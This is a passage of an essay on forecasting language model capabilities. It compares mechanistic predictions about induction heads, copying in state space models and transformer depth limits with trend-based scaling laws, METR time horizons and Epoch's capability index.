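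Smeared keys add only one parameter per head, so they give the model little extra capacity. The researchers reasoned that if induction heads are the main cause of learning from context, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the same sudden improvement as deeper models, and deeper models might improve earlier than they do without smeared keys. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models did improve suddenly, and models with two or more layers improved earlier.

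This is one of the best mechanistic forecasts because it predicts how an architecture would behave, and nobody would have thought of that architecture without knowing the mechanism. But the hypothesis and the result appear in the same paper, so outsiders can't check which came first.

### Why a fixed-size memory should copy badly

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the text. A state space model, such as Mamba, compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, which it updates with each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but it should make exact copying harder, because the model compresses the text before later tokens determine which parts it must copy.

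The limit follows from counting. There are V^n different strings of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, while a memory of *b* bits can be in only 2^b different states. A model that can copy every such string needs a different state for each, so

n ≤ b / log₂ V

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each random token takes 15.6 bits, and a memory of 1,000 bits could hold at most 64 of them.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al., 2024) proved a version of this limit. It also proved that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier and copying the token that came next, much as an induction head does. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned to copy from far fewer examples than state space models and handled longer strings than they had trained on. They began to fail when a string contained long repeated passages, as the lookup account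 predicts.

They then asked existing language models to find one person's number in a made-up phone book. When the book had at least 70 entries, a Pythia model with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. A forecaster who compared only size would have expected the opposite.

The counting limit doesn't explain this failure, though. That Mamba model's memory consists of about 5.2 million numbers. Even if each could hold only one reliable bit, the memory would have room for more than 300,000 random tokens, and a phone book with 70 entries takes only one or two thousand. The model probably failed to learn how to store and retrieve so many details, a problem the proof does not cover. The forecast got the direction right, but using the proof to predict the length at which copying fails would have given an answer more than 100 times too long.

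*Zoology* (Arora et al., 2023) had reported a similar weakness in gated convolutions, another architecture that needs less computation than a transformer. Gated convolutions mix tokens mainly by their distance from each other rather than by their content. Transformers predicted ordinary text better, and 82 per cent of the difference came from tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text, the pattern that induction heads complete. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million weights did better than a gated convolution with 1.4 billion. This explanation came after the gap was known, but it suggested a remedy. Adding a little attention where tokens repeat closed almost the whole gap.

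### Hybrid designs

If these architectures copy poorly because they lack attention, a few attention layers should restore copying without adding much computation. *Jamba* (2024), from AI21 Labs, describes a hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. In smaller trial versions, a pure Mamba model often ignored the format of the examples in its prompt. When asked to label film reviews as positive or negative, it might answer "Very Good". The hybrid followed the format, and the researchers found heads in its attention layers that behaved like induction heads.

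Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at Nvidia ran a larger comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), with models of 8 billion weights. The pure state space models matched or beat a transformer on many tests but did worse on the phone-book test and on multiple-choice questions with worked examples. They did much better on the same multiple-choice questions when scored on the text of the answers, so like the middle-sized Chinchilla model, they seemed to have the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its letter. A hybrid in which only 4 of 56 layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

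This comparison comes closest to an independent test of the forecast. Jelassi and colleagues published the phone-book task, and a few months later another team found the same weakness in models about three times as large as the largest in the original study.

### Why did the architectural forecasts do comparatively well?

Copying is unusually easy to reason about because any model that copies an arbitrary string has to store the string and find the right place in it. Researchers can check whether a design meets both requirements without knowing what circuits training will build. Chan and colleagues also trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older type of model with a fixed-size memory, on the data that taught transformers to use their context. The recurrent networks had the same number of layers and weights as the transformers, but none did better than chance on new characters.

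The forecasts were also limited to which of two designs would copy better. They did not cover how well either would copy, and the phone-book calculation shows how far off a more precise forecast could be. They also gave little information about other abilities. State space models were no worse on most of the tests that Waleffe and colleagues ran, so the proof was not a reliable guide to how good they would be as language models in general.

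Nobody has a list of requirements for most capabilities that matter to developers, like the one for copying. A model might write a proof by recalling a similar one, by trying many steps and checking each, or by combining several lemmas it knows, and these methods use memory and attention differently. Barez and colleagues list whether mechanistic findings transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. A developer planning a hybrid with four attention layers can reasonably forecast that it will find a number in a phone book, but has no comparable argument about whether it will prove a new theorem.

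## How have past claims about what language models cannot do fared?

Researchers argued that a fixed-size memory would make copying harder, and later experiments found this weakness. Researchers have also inferred much broader limits from how language models work, including some meant to hold for every future model of the same kind. Several of these claims are now old enough to check against newer models.

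### Errors that accumulate

A language model cannot take back a token once it has written it. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, concluded that long answers must go wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the most cited version of his argument to a paper from 2022. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

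P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

A 1,000-token answer is correct about 0.004 per cent of the time if the error rate per token is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of the time if it is 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent of the time if it is 0.01 per cent.

The forecast depends heavily on *e*, which the argument leaves unspecified. LeCun said that training can reduce *e* but cannot remove the problem, in a thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. Success at any particular length is therefore consistent with the argument if *e* is small enough. The definite predictions are that accuracy falls towards zero as answers get longer and that only a different kind of model can prevent this. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun still included the formula in his September 2025 slides and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

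Miranda accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. The last one matters most for reasoning. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and, once it has gone wrong, finds and repairs the mistake with probability *r* at each later step. The probability of being on track after *n* steps is then

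s_n = (1 − e) · s_(n−1) + r · (1 − s_(n−1))

which settles at r / (r + e). With an error rate of 1 per cent, the results are:

| Chance of repair at each step | On track at step 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |

These figures suit a mathematics problem, where only the final answer counts, but would be too optimistic for a text in which every sentence has to be right the first time. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same objection without algebra, saying that a model can write a wrong answer while reasoning, then revise it and end with the right one.

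Experiments on reasoning models also count against the formula. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights write chains of thought for two sets of competition mathematics problems, then erased the chains before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. If every extra token only added another chance of a fatal error, the models should have done better without the chains.

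These models still write one token at a time, so they improved without the redesign that LeCun thought necessary. Developers trained them with reinforcement learning to produce better chains and changed the surrounding system, for example by letting a program check each step of a proof. Meanwhile, the tasks these systems complete have grown much longer. Miranda proposes to test the two formulas against each other on models that work with a proof checker, but has not yet published results.

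*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun granted that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. He has not changed his conclusion. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he dismissed the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". His new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build models that learn from video, sound and other sources besides text. He also bases his conclusion about language models on what text leaves out, so it could be right even if the error formula is wrong.

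### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A chain of thought lets a transformer correct mistakes and also carry out computations that it could not do in a single pass through its layers.

A person given five cups in a row and a list of shuffles, each rearranging all five, would work out the final order by applying one shuffle at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build only on the results of the layer below. If the list is long enough, the transformer has too few layers to apply the shuffles one by one.

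William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal formalized this intuition in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They proved that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Following long lists of shuffles is outside TC⁰ if a standard but unproven conjecture is true. They also forecast that "any massively scaled up model" would probably have similar limits, because developers can train very large models only if the computations run mostly in parallel.

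*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what changes when a transformer can write intermediate tokens and read them on the next pass.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Also anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as tracking the cups |
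| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that transformers with no limit on the number of tokens can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The proofs of what transformers can do assume idealised attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs.

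He and colleagues tested the boundary with a problem equivalent to the five cups, with 60 possible final arrangements. They trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved lists of every length, but fell to guessing when the researchers erased what they had written. Models trained without this written chain did well on short lists and failed on long ones, though models with more layers handled longer lists before failing. Reinforcement learning did not help models solve the problem without the chain. Open reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell to guessing without their chains.

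Their proof covers every transformer of fixed depth, however developers train it, so it is also a forecast about models that nobody has built. A larger transformer that answers without a chain of thought will also guess if the list is long enough. The mathematics scores are weaker evidence for the theory, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems. A model that has learned to write a chain first may also answer badly without one because it has had little practice answering directly.

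The 2022 theorem is sound, but it covers only a single pass through a model. Developers could run the model for many passes without changing its weights or architecture, so anyone who read the theorem as a forecast that language models would never follow long sequences of steps would have been wrong.

The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, and real inputs may never get long enough for it to matter. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve problems like the cups if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 shuffles, and 24 are enough for nearly 17 million. If each round took four layers, a model with GPT-3's 96 layers could in principle follow all 17 million in one pass.

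Like other arguments based on a model's design, though, this one shows only what training could produce. The same is true of the more optimistic theorems about chains of thought.

### Why multiplication looked impossible

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers solve problems with many steps by matching parts of them to computations seen in training, rather than by learning general procedures, and that their mistakes accumulate on larger or less familiar problems. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

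The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Writing out the intermediate steps did not fix this, and neither did training for much longer in the hope of grokking. The working looked like pattern matching in places. When the model multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error.

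They supported the second half of the argument with a calculation that has the same form and limit as the repair formula above. But they assumed that a model recovers from a mistake only by luck, when a wrong intermediate result happens to lead to the right answer. Under that assumption, recovery is much rarer than error, and accuracy falls to almost nothing as problems grow. They concluded that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, although they acknowledged they could not afford to test more data or longer training.

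A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber taught GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million weights, to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps (*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, 2024). They first trained it to write out long multiplication in full. Then they removed the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training until only the question and the answer remained.

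| Model | Working written out? | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 77% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | no | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, ordinary training | no | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, working gradually removed | no | 100% | 95% | 99% |

The training set of 808,000 examples covers about one in a trillion pairs of nine-digit numbers, so the model cannot have memorised the products. It had the same architecture and size as the model that failed and differed only in its training.

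Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, worked out why gradually removing the working during training made such a difference. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, both with this method and with ordinary training. It got every product in the test set right with the gradual method, but only about 1 per cent with ordinary training. The ordinary training did produce 81 per cent of the individual digits correctly, and the errors were concentrated in the middle of the answer. Each digit is calculated from the products in its column and the carry from the column to its right, so the middle digits depend on many pairs of digits at once.

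| Digit of the answer, from the right | Products in its own column | Products that can affect it, including through carries | With ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | learned early |
| 2nd | 2 | 3 | learned early |
| 3rd | 3 | 6 | learned later |
| 4th to 7th | 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 10 to 16 | never learned |
| 8th | 0 | 16 | learned early |

(The model can often guess the eighth digit from the leading digits of the two numbers.)

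In the successful model, heads in the first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored their products at earlier positions. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for each column. Ordinary training never produced this arrangement because it settled into a solution that got the easy digits right, and small changes to that solution could not improve the rest. A 12-layer model got stuck in the same way.

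Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the small model one extra task during training, predicting each column's total, including the carry. It then reached 99 per cent accuracy without seeing any written working. They had used the mechanism to identify what the model was missing, and supplying it fixed the failure. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) goes further and attributes the failure to writing the problem as a single line. If the digit products form a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and the paper claims that 321 weights are enough. However, that network was built for multiplication, so the result does not show how a language model would learn to multiply.

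Part of what Dziri and colleagues predicted has held up. They had calculated that the first and last digits of a product depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers, and so expected models to get those digits right without doing the whole calculation. Bai and colleagues' badly trained model failed in just that way. Neither of the later papers tested models on longer numbers than they had trained on, so they also leave the failure on larger problems unanswered. What they refute is the step from that failure to an inherent limit. *Faith and Fate* itself notes that transformers can in theory express all its tasks, so fixed depth was never the obstacle. (Commercial models that multiply correctly today may also be using a calculator, as Bai and colleagues point out, which changes the surrounding system and leaves the question about the model open.)

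### Predictions from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) considered how a system trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text would behave, and derived three predictions about language models. The models should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. They should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. They should also do worse when the question is unlikely, but by less than when the answer is.

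The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The last term matters because, in practice, a model never matches inputs to outputs with complete certainty. If it did, every wrong output would get a probability of zero. For example, if a model is decoding a cipher, the letters alone might make the right sentence 20 times as probable as a wrong one. But if the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the wrong sentence ends up 5 times as probable as the right one.

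GPT-4 did make such mistakes. One cipher, used online to hide spoilers, shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages in this cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. A shift of 12 places is no harder but is over 100 times rarer online. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a 12-place shift, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

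McCoy and colleagues made predictions of the form "X is harder than Y" and explicitly did not argue that language models cannot do X. A better prompt or a better model could therefore raise scores on both X and Y without contradicting their predictions.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 differed from the earlier models in both its training and the way it ran, but it was still less accurate when the correct answer was unlikely. On the cipher, it scored 92 per cent for the most likely sentences and 47 per cent for the least likely. It also used more tokens on unlikely answers in all four tasks tested.

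The gap in performance between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent when using the second letters, which is a rarer task. But these scores are too close to perfect to show much of a difference, and o1 needed far more tokens for the second-letter version. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

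This is a good record for a prediction published before o1 existed. But the prediction was not very risky, because five earlier models had shown the same pattern and anyone could have assumed that it would continue. McCoy and colleagues also thought that training for reasoning might weaken the effect, but their account did not indicate by how much. A user who wanted to decode messages would have cared more about the scores than about the pattern, and o1 did nearly as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 did on the most likely ones.

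In 2026, models still showed something similar to the pull of familiar text. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined how two leading models played simple games without instructions. The models often failed because they mistook a game for another one they knew from training. This fits McCoy and colleagues' account, although the analysis was not designed to test it.

### A store of programs

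François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has described a language model as a large store of reusable programs. In his account, a prompt retrieves one program or a blend of several, which the model then applies. If he is right, models should do well on tasks that resemble their training data and badly on tasks that require a new program, even if every step of that program is familiar.

Chollet's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025 his team reported that o3, then a leading reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 3.0 per cent. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent. Anyone who took the account to mean that language models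 would keep failing these puzzles would have been wrong within 14 months.

Chollet attributes the progress to the addition of search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competition whose best entry scored 24 per cent, calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of the year. A system with such a loop keeps revising a program for the puzzle it is working on, so it does not have to retrieve the right one at the first attempt. The report came out before the 92.5 per cent result, but a reasoning model can do something similar in its chain of thought by proposing a rule, checking it against the example grids and trying again.

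On this reading, the account of what a model does in a single retrieval may still be right, and the systems that now solve the puzzles do more than retrieve. But the account then becomes hard to refute. One can attribute any success either to search or to a larger store of programs, since developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles. To test the account, someone would have to specify in advance the puzzles for which a given system has no program and could not find one by searching.

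The foundation's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of the unfamiliar games mentioned above. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. That September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's features for managing long contexts. The foundation observed that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for planning moves, which looks much more like writing a new program than retrieving an old one.

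Scores on these games also depend on software outside the model. The test set-up originally discarded the oldest messages once a game's record passed 175,000 characters, so a model could lose what it had learned about the rules. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its weights unchanged, did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense old messages instead of losing them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responds that it is fair to use settings available to every customer, but not software custom-made for the benchmark. A forecast of what a model can do is incomplete unless it specifies these settings.

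### Which forecasts held up?

McCoy and colleagues' forecast about unlikely answers held up because it compares two cases under the same conditions, so a general improvement in models does not refute it. The forecast from the formal limits held up because it was limited to transformers that answer without a chain of thought. Neither forecast sets an upper limit on what later systems can do.

The forecasters who were wrong treated something developers could change as a fixed property of language models. The error formula assumes that models cannot correct their mistakes. The claim about multiplication assumed that transformers could not learn a procedure if they did not learn it through ordinary training. Forecasters could have noticed both assumptions at the time, because LeCun's slides stated that errors were independent and *Faith and Fate* acknowledged that transformers could express solutions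 to the tasks.

Publishing a limit also gives people a reason to overcome it. Deng and colleagues chose multiplication partly because GPT-4 was still bad at it, and the ARC Prize pays people to solve the puzzles that models fail. A limit that follows from the task itself is harder to overcome. Tracking the cups takes more sequential steps as the list grows, and copying an arbitrary string takes enough memory to hold it, however the model is trained. But engineers can often supply what the task requires by letting the model write more tokens or by adding a few attention layers.

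The safer forecasts are less useful to a developer. Knowing in 2023 that unlikely sentences would remain harder to decode would not have helped predict whether o1 would decode 5 or 47 per cent of them. These cases are too few and too well known to give a success rate for mechanistic forecasts of limits. People are more likely to remember a bold claim that failed than a modest one that came true, and nobody has collected all the forecasts of this kind that researchers made in a given year and checked how each one turned out.

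## Do forecasts that ignore mechanisms do better?

Many forecasters measure how scores have changed as models have grown, fit a curve to the results and extend it, without asking how the models perform the tasks.

### Predicting GPT-4's scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts. Although GPT-4 is long out of date, the report is an unusually clear record of what the forecasters knew and when they knew it.

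The first forecast was of the loss. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models in the same way and measured their loss on code from inside the company, which was not in the training data. It then fitted

L(C) = a · C^b + c

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss fell very close to the curve.

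The second forecast was of GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. If *p* is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, the curve was roughly

−(average of ln p over the problems) = α · C^(−k)

If k is 0.3, the left side halves with every tenfold increase in computation. Halving the logarithm of *p* means taking the square root of *p*, so a success rate of 1 per cent would rise to 10 per cent after a tenfold increase, 32 per cent after a hundredfold increase and 56 per cent after a thousandfold increase. With one attempt at each problem, the smallest model would fail almost every time, so OpenAI relied on many attempts.

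OpenAI finalized this forecast before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

No circuit-based forecast has come close to covering a thousandfold increase. But outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the dates, and the method works only for problems that every smaller model sometimes solves. OpenAI also does not report a forecast of GPT-4's headline HumanEval score, which was 67 per cent.

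The same report includes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse, and the earlier scores gave no sign of the reversal.

### How often do test scores follow a curve?

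*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies OpenAI's formula to school mathematics problems and counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right. With more attempts, the exponent rose from 0.121 to 0.375. At the higher exponent, ten times as much computation would remove 58 per cent of the removable part of the negative logarithm, compared with 24 per cent at the lower one. A forecaster can therefore choose the number of attempts that makes the trend easiest to extend. But one success in 1,000 attempts may matter little to someone who wants a model to be right the first time.

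Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often test scores follow a regular curve at all. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss by

score = a · e^(c·x) + b

where x measures how badly a model predicts a chosen body of text. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

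The results also depended on the text used to measure x. When Lourie and colleagues used ordinary web pages, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve on a test of common sense. When they used computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a test of conversational questions, the same change reversed which collection looked better. Even when two studies used the same text to measure x, scores on another test, CommonsenseQA, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices.

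Lourie and colleagues' 39 per cent measures how often a curve fits the whole range of models, which is easier than predicting the large ones from the small ones. On the other hand, some irregularities are visible in advance. A forecaster who sees scores scattered at random knows not to extend them, but a flat line before a sudden jump gives no warning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scoring also causes part of the difficulty of forecasting.

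Loss predicts capabilities better when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same training text and the same loss have similar capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they divide text into tokens. But developers usually change the training text between generations.

The methods so far need a series of models trained for the purpose. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) instead used about 100 public models. Model families differ in how much capability they get from the same amount of computation, so it described each model by a few underlying measures of capability and related other scores to those. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly then followed an S-shaped curve. On such a curve, successive models might score 2,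 5 and 12 per cent before later ones reach 50 and 88 per cent, so the first three scores could be enough to forecast the later ones.

Ruan and colleagues also used scores on simpler tests to accurately predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents, on tasks that take many steps. GPT-4 was already public, so they were not forecasting a future model's performance. To do that, they would first have to predict the future model's scores on the simpler tests.

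### Making a capability appear earlier

All these curves can be extrapolated only once models show some progress. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to use only models that still score near chance to forecast when a capability would appear.

They found that fine-tuning on a task makes scores rise above chance in weaker models than prompting does. The more examples they used, the weaker the models could be. They described each set of scores with a line that is flat and then bends upwards,

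score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score of a model that cannot do the task, and E is the loss at which scores start to rise. They then fitted a second formula to how this bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

To forecast what happens without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. In the hypothetical case below, α is 1 and the bend moves by 0.1 nats for every tenfold change in the number of examples.

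| Examples | Loss at which scores start to rise |
|---|---|
| 10,000, used for fine-tuning | 2.1 |
| 1,000, used for fine-tuning | 2.0 |
| 100, used for fine-tuning | 1.9 |
| 10, in the prompt only | 1.8 (forecast) |

If the best available model has a loss of 1.85, it cannot yet do the task from a prompt. The forecast is that a model with a loss below 1.8 will begin to do it, and an ordinary scaling law gives the size needed to reach that loss.

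Snell and colleagues fitted their formulas to checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion weights and tested them on models with 7 and 13 billion. The four tests covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which scores actually began to rise, and the forecasts for all four tests were.

They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to see how early they could have made the forecast. For exam questions, the first models to show the capability had used 4.3 times as much computation as the models in the fit. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. The largest Chinchilla model had ten times as many weights as the next largest, so if both had been trained on the same amount of text, it would have been beyond the range of these forecasts.

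This is the best way so far to forecast a capability that no small model shows, and it doesn't require knowing how the model does the task. I'm more cautious about its accuracy, partly because Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four tests and may have chosen theirs with some hindsight. An error of 0.1 nats can also be large for big models, as another of their forecasts shows.

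That forecast concerned APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16 per cent of them. After fine-tuning it and two smaller versions, Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss 0.15 nats lower. They converted that loss to a model size of about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size almost threefold. They could not check the forecast because that would take a larger model trained on the same data.

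*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the method to SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software bugs. Fine-tuning raised the share of bugs fixed by models with 8 and 14 billion parameters from 5 per cent to as much as 44 per cent. The fitted law had an R² of 0.95 for one model and 0.99 for the other. A close fit to these two models is much weaker evidence than a correct forecast for a larger one.

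Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the bend. It may speed up a change that more pretraining would also have produced, or it may bring out an ability the model already has. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills. The method also needs examples of the task, which may not exist for a capability nobody has thought of.

### Broad trends in 2026

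Other forecasters track progress across the whole industry. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
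| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. The other two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Extended from GPT-5, the slower rate gives a horizon of about 7 hours for February 2026, and the faster rate gives about 15. The actual horizon was 12 hours, closer to the faster rate's forecast, but a forecaster could not have known from the curve alone which period to extrapolate.

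The measure has also reached its upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. As of early October 2026, METR did not appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from this measure whether the trend has continued.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model of September 2026 should have scored about 166. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch's estimate used data from the first few months of this period, but the remaining months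 are a fair test of it.

Yet progress on individual tests was very uneven. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped between the spring and September of 2026, but the jump barely shows in the index, so someone who knew only that the index would gain about 15 points could not have predicted it.

People can also forecast by judgement, using trends, mechanisms or anything else they know. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Experts therefore have good reason to compare their predictions with a simple trend, but this does not show that extending a trend would have been more accurate on the same questions.

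### How far ahead can each method reach?

The forecasts whose range has been measured differ enormously in how far ahead they work. Howe's alarm for induction, which checks for a previous-token head, is included for comparison.

| Forecast | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss curve | smaller models trained in the same way | average loss | 10,000 times the computation |
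| OpenAI's HumanEval curve | smaller models that sometimes succeed | success rate on a group of problems | 1,000 times |
| Snell and colleagues' law | fine-tuning examples of the task | loss at which scores start to rise | 2 to 4 times |
| Howe's alarm | access to a model during training | when the model will learn to copy | about 1.2 times |

The ranges are only roughly comparable, because each forecast had its own standard of success and Howe's concerns a single training run. OpenAI's curves can forecast so far ahead largely because they predict quantities that smaller models already show. For capabilities that smaller models lack, the range falls from 1,000 times the computation to at most four times. Forecasters who ignore mechanisms therefore have much the same difficulty predicting such capabilities as those who study circuits, although Snell and colleagues have got further.

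Trends are also better at predicting how much models will improve than at predicting what they will be able to do. A developer who correctly forecasts the loss or the Epoch index still has to work out whether the next model can find security flaws in software. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was about a particular capability, but only because OpenAI had chosen the test and measured smaller models on it first.

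### Can anyone explain such a system from its parts?

Some researchers think that mechanistic explanations will never predict better than forecasts that ignore mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

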